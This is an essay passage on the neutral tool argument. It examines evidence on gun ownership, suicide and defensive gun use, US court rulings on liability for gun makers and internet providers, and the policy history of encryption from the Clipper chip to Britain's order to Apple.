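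The second possibility, the counterpart of the determined attacker, is that handgun owners were already at higher risk of suicide for other reasons. Studdert and colleagues had no medical histories, so they tested for such differences indirectly. Heavy drinking raises the risk of suicide, but handgun owners did not die of alcoholic liver disease more often than other people. The researchers calculated that a hidden trait could explain the whole association only if it raised the risk of suicide about sixfold and was about six times as common among owners. Earlier national surveys had found similar rates of depression and suicidal thoughts among people with and without guns.

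Some people buy a gun in order to kill themselves. About 14% of the owners' gun suicides came within 30 days of purchase, and some of these people might have found another method if a dealer had turned them away. An existing plan to die is a weaker explanation for the 52% that came more than a year after purchase. But the association between ownership and gun suicide was also weaker by then. Owners' rate of gun suicide was 5.4 times that of non-owners in the second and third years, 1.6 times in years four to six and 2.6 times after that. A fairly modest hidden difference between buyers and non-buyers could produce a ratio of 1.6.

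Fatality rates for suicide attempts support the causal reading. *Three leading suicide methods in the United States, 2017–2019* gives a rate of about 90% for attempts with a gun. *Declines in the Lethality of Suicide Attempts Explain the Decline in Suicide* uses Australian records in which the rate was 74% for guns and 1.4% for poisoning, by far the most common method. Recorded attempts nearly doubled between 1994 and 2007, from 16,797 to 32,304 a year, but deaths fell from 2,287 to 1,787 because the share of attempts that were fatal dropped from 12% to 5.2%. Some of the growth in attempts may come from hospitals recording milder cases, but that would not explain the fall in deaths.

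The choice of method partly reflects intent, so these rates are open to the same doubt as Zimring's. Yet suicide attempts are often impulsive responses to a passing crisis, and Studdert and colleagues note that most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide.

Some people would switch to another highly lethal method, and a gun restriction would not save them. *A century of suicide* describes a sustained rise in American deaths by hanging since the early 1990s. Switching by people who could not get a gun cannot fully explain that rise, because gun suicides among American men also rose from the mid-2000s.

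### Counting defensive gun uses

To test the defence claim on guns, researchers first have to count defensive gun uses. In these incidents, someone uses a gun against a perceived attacker or intruder, usually by showing or mentioning it rather than firing. Estimates of how often this happens in the United States differ by a factor of about forty.

The low estimates of defensive gun use come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, a large government survey that asks people about crimes against them. *Lifetime and Past-Year Defensive Gun Use* (Anestis, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports that McDowall, Loftin and colleagues analysed the survey's data for 1987 to 2021 and found 61,000 to 65,000 defensive uses a year. The best-known high estimate, 2.2 to 2.5 million a year, comes from *Armed Resistance to Crime* (Kleck and Gertz, 1995). For that study, interviewers telephoned 4,977 adults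 in 1993 and asked whether they or anyone in their household had used a gun for protection in the past five years, and if so, whether it had happened in the past twelve months.

Kleck and Gertz were more careful than their critics sometimes suggest. They excluded uses against animals and uses by police, soldiers and guards. They counted a use only if the respondent had confronted a person, had at least threatened them with the gun, and could name the crime in progress. Supervisors called back everyone who reported a use. Kleck and Gertz also made a lower estimate that excluded 26 doubtful cases.

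Even so, a small rate of false reports can ruin an estimate of a rare event. Let t be the true share of adults who used a gun defensively in the past year, m the share of those people who keep quiet about it, and f the share of everyone else who wrongly report a use. The survey will then find

observed share = t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

Suppose the true share of defensive gun users is 0.1%, or 5 people in a sample of 5,000. If 1.3% of the other 4,995 report a use that did not happen, or that happened two years ago, the survey records 65 false cases. Even if none of the five real users report theirs, the observed share is 1.3%. Among the roughly 190 million American adults in 1993, that would imply about 2.5 million defensive users, when the true number would be 190,000. Failing to report real uses has much less effect, because the survey can miss at most five people this way. *Defensive Gun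 Uses* makes the same point about a later telephone survey.

The government survey avoids most false reports by asking about self-protection only after a respondent has described a crime. If 150 people in 5,000 report a crime, a 1.3% error rate among those 150 produces about two false cases. But the survey misses every defensive use by someone who did not mention the crime.

Kleck and Gertz think the government survey misses nearly all defensive gun uses. Its interviewers work for the federal government, know the respondent's name and address, and never ask directly about using a gun. In 1992, 88% of the violent crimes that people reported to the survey happened away from the victim's home, where most people could not legally carry a gun at the time, so a victim who mentioned having one would often have been confessing to a crime. In a later reply to the public-health researcher David Hemenway,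 Kleck and Gertz added that people normally hide their own illegal acts from interviewers rather than invent them. In the formula, they believe m is large for the government survey and f is close to zero for theirs.

They also point out that at least thirteen earlier surveys had asked about defensive use, and that the eleven with usable data all implied more than 700,000 uses a year. Cook and Ludwig (1996), who were sceptical of such high numbers, reported in *You Got Me* that a 1994 survey that asked directly implied at least 1.5 million defensive users, a result they doubted. The agreement between surveys rules out a quirk of one questionnaire, but false reports could still affect every survey that asks all its respondents about defensive use. The National Academies reviewed the dispute in 2005 and described the answers to this seemingly simple question as confusing.

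Kleck and Gertz got a higher annual figure by asking about the past year than by asking about the past five years and dividing by five. They concluded that people forget older incidents, but the one-year figure could also be too high. People also remember events as more recent than they were, and incidents wrongly moved into the reporting period inflate a one-year estimate more than a five-year one.

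### The newest surveys

Estimates of defensive gun use still differ widely despite better samples. English (2024), in *2021 National Firearms Survey*, questioned 16,708 gun owners and estimated 1.67 million defensive uses a year. The survey became influential before peer review. Azrael, Blocher and colleagues (2024), in *A Critique of Findings on Gun Ownership, Use, and Imagined Use*, counted roughly 50 legal briefs that cited it. A 2026 repeat, reported in American Rifleman's *A New Armed Citizen Survey That is Endlessly Fascinating*, raised the estimate to about 2.2 million, and 37.6% of owners said they had ever used a gun defensively. Everytown (2025), a gun-control organisation, puts the annual number at about 69,000.

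Anestis and colleagues surveyed 3,000 adults with access to a gun in 2024. Only 8.3% reported ever using one defensively, and fewer than 1% reported any of the defensive uses the survey listed, such as showing a gun to someone threatening them, in the past year. The researchers present this as evidence that defensive use is rare. But about 0.7% had shown a gun to a threatening person in that year, or roughly 700,000 people nationally, which is over ten times the number of incidents in the government survey.

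English's lifetime figure also has some outside support. It is 37.6% of gun owners, or about 12% of all adults, since about a third of adults own guns. *Lifetime Prevalence of Nonfatal Firearm Victimization*, based on a 2025 survey of 7,034 adults, gives 12.6%. In the same survey, 5.2% of adults admitted having used a gun offensively, and they were far more likely than others to report defensive uses too. In a feud, each side may sincerely describe itself as the defender. Kleck and Gertz did not try to judge whether the uses they counted were lawful.

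Death counts offer a check on survey answers that does not depend on memory. Rencken, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Disparities in the prevalence and reporting of civilian justifiable firearm homicide*, found that officials had classed 1,887 of 69,450 gun homicides between 2016 and 2022, or 2.7%, as justified killings by civilians. The same share of all American gun homicides in those years would be about 450 deaths a year. In English's 2026 survey, owners reported firing in just under a quarter of defensive uses, which would be about 520,000 incidents a year. If one in six people with a gunshot wound dies, as in criminal shootings, 450 deaths would mean about 2,700 people hit, or one for every 190 incidents in which the owner fired.

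Warning shots explain part of this, and officials no doubt miss some justified killings. But even if they missed four out of five, defenders would have hit someone only about once in 40 such incidents. This suggests the survey greatly overstates how often people fire in self-defence, though it is weaker evidence about the more common case, in which nobody fires.

### Whether the gun helped the defender

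Even an agreed number of defensive gun uses would not settle the defence claim, because some of the victims would have escaped unharmed without a gun. Kleck and Gertz cite earlier research in which people who used a gun to resist robbers or attackers were less likely to be injured than people who did not resist. Anestis and colleagues, citing other work, see little evidence that a gun prevents injury or loss of property. Differences in circumstances may distort these comparisons, much as differences in intent do in the studies of attackers. For example, a shopkeeper who has time to reach the gun under the counter may already be in less danger than one with a knife at his throat.

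The substitution and defence claims are difficult to hold together in their strict forms. If a robber could do just as much harm with a knife, it is not obvious why a shopkeeper needs a gun to stop him. Gun-rights advocates can reasonably answer that a gun helps the weak more than the strong, so an elderly shopkeeper gains more from having one than a young robber does. But they then accept that the weapon changes the outcome.

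## Gun makers in court: who answers for a user's crime

If the weapon changes the outcome, the company that made it contributed to the victim's death. According to the responsibility claim, only the shooter should answer for that death. American judges have had to decide how far this is right. They developed much of their approach in lawsuits where copyright owners wanted toolmakers to pay for films and songs their customers had copied.

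### Video recorders, file sharing and internet access

In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, an early home video recorder. Some buyers used it to copy films illegally, and the film studio Universal sued Sony. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the machine was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a broadcast to watch later. The Court borrowed this test from patent law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

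The test favors makers because it depends on what a product can do, not on what most people do with it. Grokster distributed software for swapping files directly between computers, and its users mostly swapped copyrighted music and video. The Supreme Court ruled against Grokster in 2005 because it had taken "active steps" to encourage infringement, such as marketing its software to users of Napster, a similar program. The ruling rested on this promotion and not on the share of use that was infringing, so a company with the same software and more careful advertising might have won.

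Lower courts went further than these two rulings and also held a company liable if it knew about a customer's infringement and materially contributed to it. Cox v. Sony tested that rule on Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, a firm working for Sony's music business and other copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices that someone had used a particular connection to share music illegally. In that time, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. But Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement in the notices. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

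On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas wrote in the majority opinion (reprinted by FindLaw) that a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough, even if the provider does little to stop them. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the decision apparently ended the lower courts' rule. The Congressional Research Service expects it to protect AI companies, among others, when customers use their tools to infringe. A service tailored to wrongdoing still gets no protection, and some lawmakers have applied a similar idea to image models built to make sexual pictures of people without their consent.

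Justice Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out too many grounds for liability. Under the older common law of aiding and abetting, knowledge can count as intent if it is specific enough. In Sotomayor's example, a person gives someone a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could hold that person liable even if they did not want the shooting to happen. Cox's knowledge was less specific. It knew which household's connection somebody had used to infringe copyright, but the infringer could have been anyone in the family or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

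### The 2005 Act

Lawsuits against gun makers fall under a separate federal statute, in force since 2005, rather than these copyright rulings. Before then, cities and victims brought many suits against the industry. Chicago sued 22 manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors in 1998, arguing that they had created a public nuisance and driven up the city's costs for police, fire services and hospitals. New Orleans argued that gun makers were negligent in their designs because they had not adopted technology, such as a fingerprint lock, that would stop anyone but the registered owner from firing.

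Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which generally bars civil suits against makers and sellers for harm "solely caused by the criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun that worked as designed (Congressional Research Service, *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act*, 2025). The act comes close to writing the responsibility claim into law, and courts have decided later cases partly on the meaning of "solely".

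Supporters of the Act feared that a single successful lawsuit could destroy the gun industry. Opponents answered that only 57 of the 10 million injury and damage suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. Senator Dianne Feinstein objected that ordinary liability law can hold a company liable for its own negligence even if someone else is also liable, and that no other industry had such immunity.

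The Act has several exceptions. One lets people sue over a defect in design or manufacture, for example if a pistol blows up in its owner's hand. But if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, the Act treats the crime as the only cause of the harm, so this exception rarely helps crime victims. They usually rely on the "predicate exception" instead. It applies when a maker or seller knowingly broke a law about selling or marketing guns, and the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause direct enough for a court to count.

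Williams v. Beemiller was a strong case under this exception. According to the complaint, a dealer in Ohio sold 87 handguns to a trafficker in a single transaction, and somebody used one of them to shoot a student in 2003. A New York court let the suit go ahead in 2012 because the plaintiffs had alleged that the defendants knowingly broke federal law on gun sales. Judges have disagreed more about laws that don't mention guns. Two federal appeals courts refused to count general public nuisance laws, while a state court in Indiana accepted one.

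### Advertising a rifle for war

The best-known use of the exception is Soto v. Bushmaster, which families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 brought against the companies that made and sold the killer's rifle. The families sued under a Connecticut law against unfair trade practices, arguing that the advertising encouraged buyers to use the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings" rather than for hunting or self-defence. The killer had dreamed as a child of joining the Army. The families argued that this made him especially susceptible to military-themed advertising, and that the advertising led him to choose this rifle over other guns available to him.

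Connecticut's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2019. It held that the trade-practices law applied to gun marketing, and that Congress had protected companies only from harm that others "solely" caused. If the advertising helped cause the shooting, the killer was not the sole cause. Remington, the main defendant, settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced the killer. The families would have found that influence hard to prove, and they would also have faced a version of the substitution claim, since he could have taken a different gun to the school.

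States have since written laws with the predicate exception in mind. At least nine states have such laws, according to a New York count reported by Stempel (2026) for Reuters. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the gun industry's challenge to New York's law, which leaves it in force.

A second advertising case, Lowy v. Daniel Defense, is at a much earlier stage. It concerns a man who fired 239 rounds at a school in Washington, DC, in April 2022. One of the disputed advertisements, according to Courthouse News, is an Instagram post of a person taking aim on a rooftop. A federal appeals court revived the suit in February 2026. According to JD Supra's *Standing on Shaky Ground* (2026), the judges were divided and ruled only on standing, here whether the plaintiffs could trace their injuries to the companies closely enough to sue. In July, Daniel Defense asked the Supreme Court to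 take the case.

### Mexico and the knowledge of crime in general

Mexico sued seven American gun makers and a distributor in 2021. It estimates that smugglers bring 200,000 guns a year across the border from the United States. Mexico argued that the makers supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to control their distribution networks, and designed and marketed some guns to appeal to drug cartels.

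The makers answered that even if they knew a small percentage of buyers might commit crimes, they would be no more accomplices than the makers of products "from kitchen knives to baseball bats to sports cars". The comparison is fair for a company that knows only that some customers are criminals, but less so for one that keeps supplying a particular shop after learning that the shop arms murderers. Mexico was trying to show that these companies had done the latter.

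A federal appeals court let Mexico's aiding-and-abetting claim proceed because the complaint expressly alleged that the gun makers knew which dealers were breaking the law. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in June 2025. Justice Kagan wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious" and "culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". According to the law firm Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), the ruling means that ordinary merchants are not liable for every criminal misuse of their goods, even if they know that some misuse will occur.

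Kagan's reasoning builds on Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The companies knew in general that terrorists had accounts, but the Court ruled for the companies. It held that aiding and abetting means consciously taking part in a wrongful act to help it succeed, and that the companies had treated the terrorists much like other users.

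Mexico's case failed for similar reasons, and the decisive one was that the makers' knowledge was too general. The makers sold to distributors, who supplied both honest and dishonest dealers, and Mexico did not allege that the makers treated lawbreakers differently from other customers. Kagan also pointed out that many law-abiding Americans buy the same models that cartels supposedly like.

After the ruling, Smith & Wesson's lawyer told the ABA Journal that the company was "not legally responsible for criminals misusing that product to hurt people". That claim is broader than the Court's decision. As the title of Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* indicates, a maker can still lose, for instance if it knowingly takes steps to promote a crime.

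### Pistols that convert to automatic fire

A standard Glock pistol fires once each time the shooter pulls the trigger. A small, cheap device called a Glock switch makes it keep firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger down. Glock does not make the switches, and federal law has banned them for decades. Everytown Law's *In Major Victory for Public Safety* quotes Chicago's mayor as saying that the city's police had recovered more than 1,300 converted Glocks by 2024.

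Chicago, Philadelphia, Minnesota and New Jersey have sued Glock, and Delaware did so in October 2026. They argue that Glock knew how easily people could convert its pistols and kept selling the same design. New Jersey wants the company to stop selling such pistols to the public through its dealers in the state and to pay for the harm the pistols have caused.

Mexico had tried a similar argument, and the appeals court rejected that part of its case but let the rest proceed. The American suits have got further by relying on state laws. New Jersey uses its public nuisance statute, and Field (2025) reports in *Glock Loses Bid To Toss New Jersey AG's Gun Violence Suit* that the judge did not think the Mexico ruling barred the state's claims. Judges in Minnesota and Chicago also refused to dismiss the suits in 2025. In April 2026 the Chicago judge turned down Glock's renewed request for an early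 appeal and would not pause discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other. Judges generally assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so none of these rulings means that Glock did anything wrong.

Knighton (2026) makes the obvious objection in the headline *Delaware Sues Glock Over What Third Parties Do With Third-Party Designed Switches*. At least two wrongdoers come between Glock and the victim, the person who made the switch and the person who fired the gun. Gun kits and printable gun files raise a similar question about who counts as the weapon's maker. But the plaintiffs can accept that both people are guilty, because their argument is that Glock is the only one of the three who can change the pistol's design.

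California has made the same point by legislation. Since 1 July 2026, its dealers may not sell a semi-automatic pistol with a cruciform trigger bar, a cross-shaped internal part, if a person can readily convert the pistol to automatic fire by hand or with household tools. Gun Talk's *Maryland Just Banned Glocks* (2026) notes that every Glock ever made has such a bar. The ban depends only on the design, so nobody has to prove what Glock knew or how it advertised. Supporters describe the law as narrow. According to Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, shops can sell the pistols again once the makers have changed them so that switches no longer work, provided they meet California's other rules.

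The federal government sees the law as a ban on an ordinary gun. The Justice Department (2026) sued California on the day the law took effect, and the acting attorney general called Glocks "the most popular type of handgun in America". Both descriptions are partly right. A redesigned pistol would be legal, but until a maker produces one, law-abiding buyers lose access to a very common gun because of what other people do with it.

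Similar laws elsewhere are also in court. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge, Kari Dooley, temporarily blocked Connecticut's law, which covered only newly made pistols. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that Dooley asked why a pistol made that day needed no regulation when the same pistol made 24 hours later was supposedly dangerous enough to restrict. The state also failed to show that the law fitted the country's history of gun regulation, as the Supreme Court has required since 2022. Under that test, the law might fail even with good evidence that redesigned pistols would save lives. Connecticut says it will keep defending the law. Gun-rights groups challenged New York's ban in August, and Glock sued in November over Maryland's, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

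### Misuse that a maker can foresee

These cases suggest that a maker is not liable for a crime merely because it knew that some customers would commit one. It may be liable if it promoted the crime or knowingly helped a particular wrongdoer, or if its product has no substantial lawful use. The responsibility claim therefore describes the default reasonably well, but not the whole law. The law is least settled on design. Sony was not liable for its recorder because the recorder had lawful uses, but the courts have not finally decided whether a gun maker must choose the less dangerous of two designs that would serve lawful owners equally well.

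The main objection to this rule is that it lets makers ignore misuse they can easily foresee, and may reward them for not finding out about it. A gun maker that audits its dealers will learn which of them supply traffickers, and it risks liability if it keeps selling to them. If it never audits them, it has only general knowledge of the problem, which isn't enough to make it liable. Sotomayor made a similar complaint about Cox, writing that internet providers could now sell a connection to every infringer who wanted one "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement".

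Ordinary negligence law works differently. Judges often explain it with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

Suppose that a pistol that resists switches costs $10 more to make, and that criminals convert one ordinary pistol in 10,000 and do $1 million of harm with it. The expected harm is $100 per pistol. Even if criminals defeated the new design four times out of five, it would prevent $20 of harm per pistol for an extra $10, and a company that refused to adopt it would be careless. Under the rule in the Mexico case, this calculation doesn't matter unless the maker consciously helped a crime.

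The gun industry's trade group, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, thinks liability of this kind would be absurd. In a Reuters story carried by the Miami Herald, its spokesman compared it to making the brewer Anheuser-Busch and the Ford Motor Company pay for drunk-driving crashes. The comparison is a good reply to a lawsuit over simply selling guns, but a weaker one to a complaint about design, because American courts let crash victims sue a car maker over a badly placed fuel tank even when a drunk driver caused the collision.

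A better defence of the rule is that juries are badly placed to weigh the benefits against the harms. Lawful owners who would pay more for a gun, or be unable to buy the one they wanted, are not in the courtroom, and neither were the hospitals and student dormitories that might have been cut off from the internet if Cox had lost. In a separate opinion in the Mexico case, summarised by the Federalist Society, Justice Jackson argued that Congress meant to leave gun regulation to legislatures. But legislatures that have tried to regulate the Glock's design now have to defend their laws under the Second Amendment, so it could turn out that neither juries nor lawmakers can act against a design that makes misuse easy.

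Congress considered a middle position. Earlier versions of the 2005 Act included an amendment by Senator Carl Levin that would have allowed suits where a company's recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of a death or injury, but the final Act left it out. Under that amendment, a maker that kept supplying a shop after police had traced many guns to it might have faced a jury, even without proof that the maker wanted the traffickers to succeed.

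## Encryption: a tool that cannot tell its users apart

A pistol maker can fit a lock that recognises the owner, and Glock can redesign a trigger bar. Programmers who write encryption software have no comparable option, because they can't make a messaging app that protects honest users and exposes criminals. Either nobody outside the conversation can read the messages, or some outsider can. This may be the best case for the neutral tool argument, although governments have disputed it for more than thirty years.

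### Why a second key is a second target

Encrypting a message scrambles it so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. With end-to-end encryption, only the phones at each end of a conversation hold the key, and the company that carries the messages never has it. This works because two phones can agree on a key without revealing it to a stranger who intercepts everything they send each other.

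A toy version uses two public numbers, 3 and 17. Alice's phone secretly picks 4, works out 3⁴ = 81, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, 13. Bob's phone secretly picks 6, works out 3⁶ = 729 and sends its remainder, 15. Alice's phone then raises 15 to the power of 4, and Bob's raises 13 to the power of 6. After dividing by 17, both get a remainder of 16, which is their shared key. The stranger has seen 3, 17, 13 and 15, but needs the 4 or the 6 to work out the key. With numbers this small, anyone could find either by trial and error, so real apps do similar sums with numbers far too large for that.

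The calculation does not depend on who Alice is or whether a judge has signed a warrant. To let the police read messages, a designer has to create another secret that opens them. For instance, an agency could store a copy of every user's key, or the company could quietly add a police account to the conversation. Anyone who steals the secret can do whatever the police could do with it.

Suppose a service has a billion users, and thieves break into one phone in a thousand each year, which lets them read the messages of a million people. If the service also keeps a store of master keys, and thieves have a 1% chance of stealing it each year, the expected number of victims rises by about ten million. Engineers can reduce the risk by splitting the store between several vaults. But the store becomes more valuable as the service grows, so a foreign intelligence agency will put more effort into reaching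 it.

### When encryption was a munition

Until the 1990s the United States listed strong encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, and a company needed a licence to sell it abroad. In practice, companies exported weakened versions. Netscape's early web browser used a 128-bit key in its American edition and a 40-bit key in its foreign one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days, using about 120 computers.

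Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It gave ordinary people much stronger encryption than the export rules allowed. Somebody put it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's entire source code as a book. The government did not try to stop the export of books, so a reader abroad could buy a copy and scan the pages.

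The futility claim is unusually well supported here, since anyone who badly wanted PGP could get it. But most people used whatever encryption came with their browser, which was weak outside America. This helped any agency that wanted to read ordinary foreign traffic, even if spies and drug traffickers had switched to PGP. In the formula for harm prevented, p was small for determined wrongdoers but not for careless ones.

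The weak keys, meant to keep foreigners' messages readable in the 1990s, also put Americans at risk long after the rules had changed. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, which tricked modern browsers and many websites into falling back on the old export-grade keys that programmers had never removed.

Two academics challenged the rules in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that its source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never did. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with Junger that the First Amendment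 protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that code also makes computers do things, and that judges should consider this when deciding how far the government may regulate it. Publishers of gun files later also argued that their code was protected speech.

The speech argument fits awkwardly with the neutral tool argument. Bernstein and Junger had to show that code was speech as well as a tool, because the First Amendment does not protect tools as such.

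Neither ruling ended the controls. In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption licensing in 1996, allowed companies to export consumer encryption products of any strength after a technical review. It also let people publish source code online if they notified the government. American companies had complained for years that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and by then the controls had little support in Congress.

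### The Clipper chip

The government also tried to build police access into domestic encryption while it was still controlling exports. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip for telephones and computers. As Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, a device with the chip began each conversation by sending a copy of that conversation's key, encrypted with another key known to the government. Two agencies would each hold half of what was needed to decrypt that copy, so neither could listen alone.

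The locked copy travelled in a 128-bit string called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The field also contained the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum, which the receiving chip used to check that the string was genuine. If the check failed, the chip did not decrypt the conversation.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, described the flaw in this design in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random string will pass the check about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze had a computer feed random strings to one of the government's devices until it accepted one, which took about 42 minutes on average. The user could then send the fake string and still use the government's strong cipher, but a police wiretapper who unlocked the field would find nonsense instead of a key.

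NIST, the government's standards agency, acknowledged in its published reply that users could defeat the access feature, but only by investing "substantial time and trouble". This was a fair answer for telephone calls, since few people would wait 42 minutes for a call to begin, but a poor one for email, where a delay matters less. In Begley's *Foiling the Clipper Chip*, Daniel Weitzner of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that the National Security Agency may have "foisted its worst nightmare on itself".

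The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let criminals keep the police out. It therefore supports the claim that police keys are futile better than it supports the warning that they give thieves a second target, although people often cite Clipper as proof of that warning. Few customers bought Clipper devices, and the government had given up on the chip by the late 1990s.

### Exceptional access

Clipper attempted what is now called exceptional access, a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data when the law allows it. Fifteen computer scientists, including Blaze, set out the case against it in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

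Abelson and colleagues first object that giving police access to encrypted messages would conflict with good engineering practice. Modern apps change keys constantly and delete the old ones, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last year's messages. If the police must be able to read those messages, somebody has to keep the old keys. Abelson and colleagues also argue that an access system would add complexity, which tends to create security flaws, and that its keys would be an obvious target for attackers. A company that builds such a system for Britain will also find it hard to claim that it can't give China the same access.

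They add that the police are better off than they claim. When officials lost the argument in the 1990s, they predicted that investigations would "go dark", but law enforcement agencies went on to collect far more data than before. Phones now record where their owners have been, for example, and phone companies keep records of who called whom.

Governments reply that nobody has an absolute right to keep evidence from a court. A British government spokesperson, quoted in Martin's *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (2026), pointed out that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and said, "The online world is no different". The analogy describes well what the law may permit, but it doesn't answer the engineering objection, because a warrant to search one house doesn't require every builder to leave a spare key with the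 police.

Officials have better arguments than this analogy. Technology companies already guard a few extremely dangerous secrets, such as the keys that prove a software update is genuine, and thieves have seldom stolen them from the largest firms. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, proposed that phone makers protect a key for unlocking seized phones in the same way. Police would need to physically have the phone, and unlocking it would permanently disable it, which would make secret mass surveillance impractical. Critics answered that companies sign updates fairly rarely but would have to use the unlocking key for thousands of police requests, which would involve many more people. Ozzie's plan is also limited to data stored on phones and doesn't cover messages in transit.

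Two technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, have also challenged the futility claim. According to Martin, they argued in a 2018 essay that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew an access scheme existed. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's chat, which would leave the encryption intact. But the company would then have to mislead the user about who was in the conversation, and a hacker or a corrupt employee could exploit the same feature.

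Evidence of how much encryption hinders investigators is patchy. The FBI said repeatedly that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 phones in one year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The evidence on child abuse is more troubling. Meta began making Facebook Messenger end-to-end encrypted by default in December 2023, and the American centre that collects reports of online child abuse received 20.5 million in 2024, down from 36.2 million in 2023. Part of the fall came from a change in how companies grouped their reports, but the centre also blamed encryption.

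### Locked phones and tapped networks

The FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple was about a locked phone, not messages in transit. A married couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, but the phone slowed down repeated guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones. A judge ordered Apple to write software that removed these protections. Apple refused, arguing that the software would work on other phones and that other police forces would soon ask for it.

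The day before the hearing, the government said that an outside party had offered another way to unlock the iPhone. A week later it had unlocked the phone and dropped the case, so the courts never decided whether they could force Apple to help. The episode is awkward for both sides. The FBI had told the court it needed Apple's help, but it managed without it. However, it got in through a flaw in the iPhone, and the police can use such flaws only until manufacturers fix them.

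Telephone networks provide the best real-world test of the second-target argument. Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to build in a way for police to tap calls with a court order. In 2024 it emerged that Chinese government hackers, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the largest companies and reached systems that handled these taps. Officials at the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency then advised Americans to use encrypted apps, a notable change of tone for the FBI. By August 2025 the bureau had counted at least 200 American organisations among the victims.

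In an earlier case, in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

Salt Typhoon shows that hackers can use an access system built for the police, though it does not prove that every such system will fail. The hackers also exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment, and they could have stolen a good deal of data even if no law had required wiretapping. In January 2025 the communications regulator told phone companies that the 1994 law obliged them to secure their networks, but it withdrew that ruling in November.

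### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's demand concerned backups. When people back up their phones to Apple's iCloud service, Apple normally holds the keys to most of the data and can hand that data over in response to a warrant. Users who turn on a feature called Advanced Data Protection keep the keys on their own devices, so Apple can't read their backups. The British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to maintain the ability to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain.

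For almost two years, ministers refused to confirm that the UK had given Apple a technical capability notice. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed it on 19 November 2026 because the government had not shown that doing so would damage national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) says that its text remains secret and that the tribunal is likely to consider in the first half of 2027 whether the notice is lawful.

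The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep an ability it has long had. This is true of Apple's ordinary backups, but Apple designed the new feature so that it would lack that ability. As a result, British users have so far lost a protection that people elsewhere could still turn on in late November 2026. Criminals in Britain who don't take care to avoid iCloud now leave readable backups. As with the export rules, how much the police gain depends on how many criminals are careless.

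### Scanning messages in the European Union

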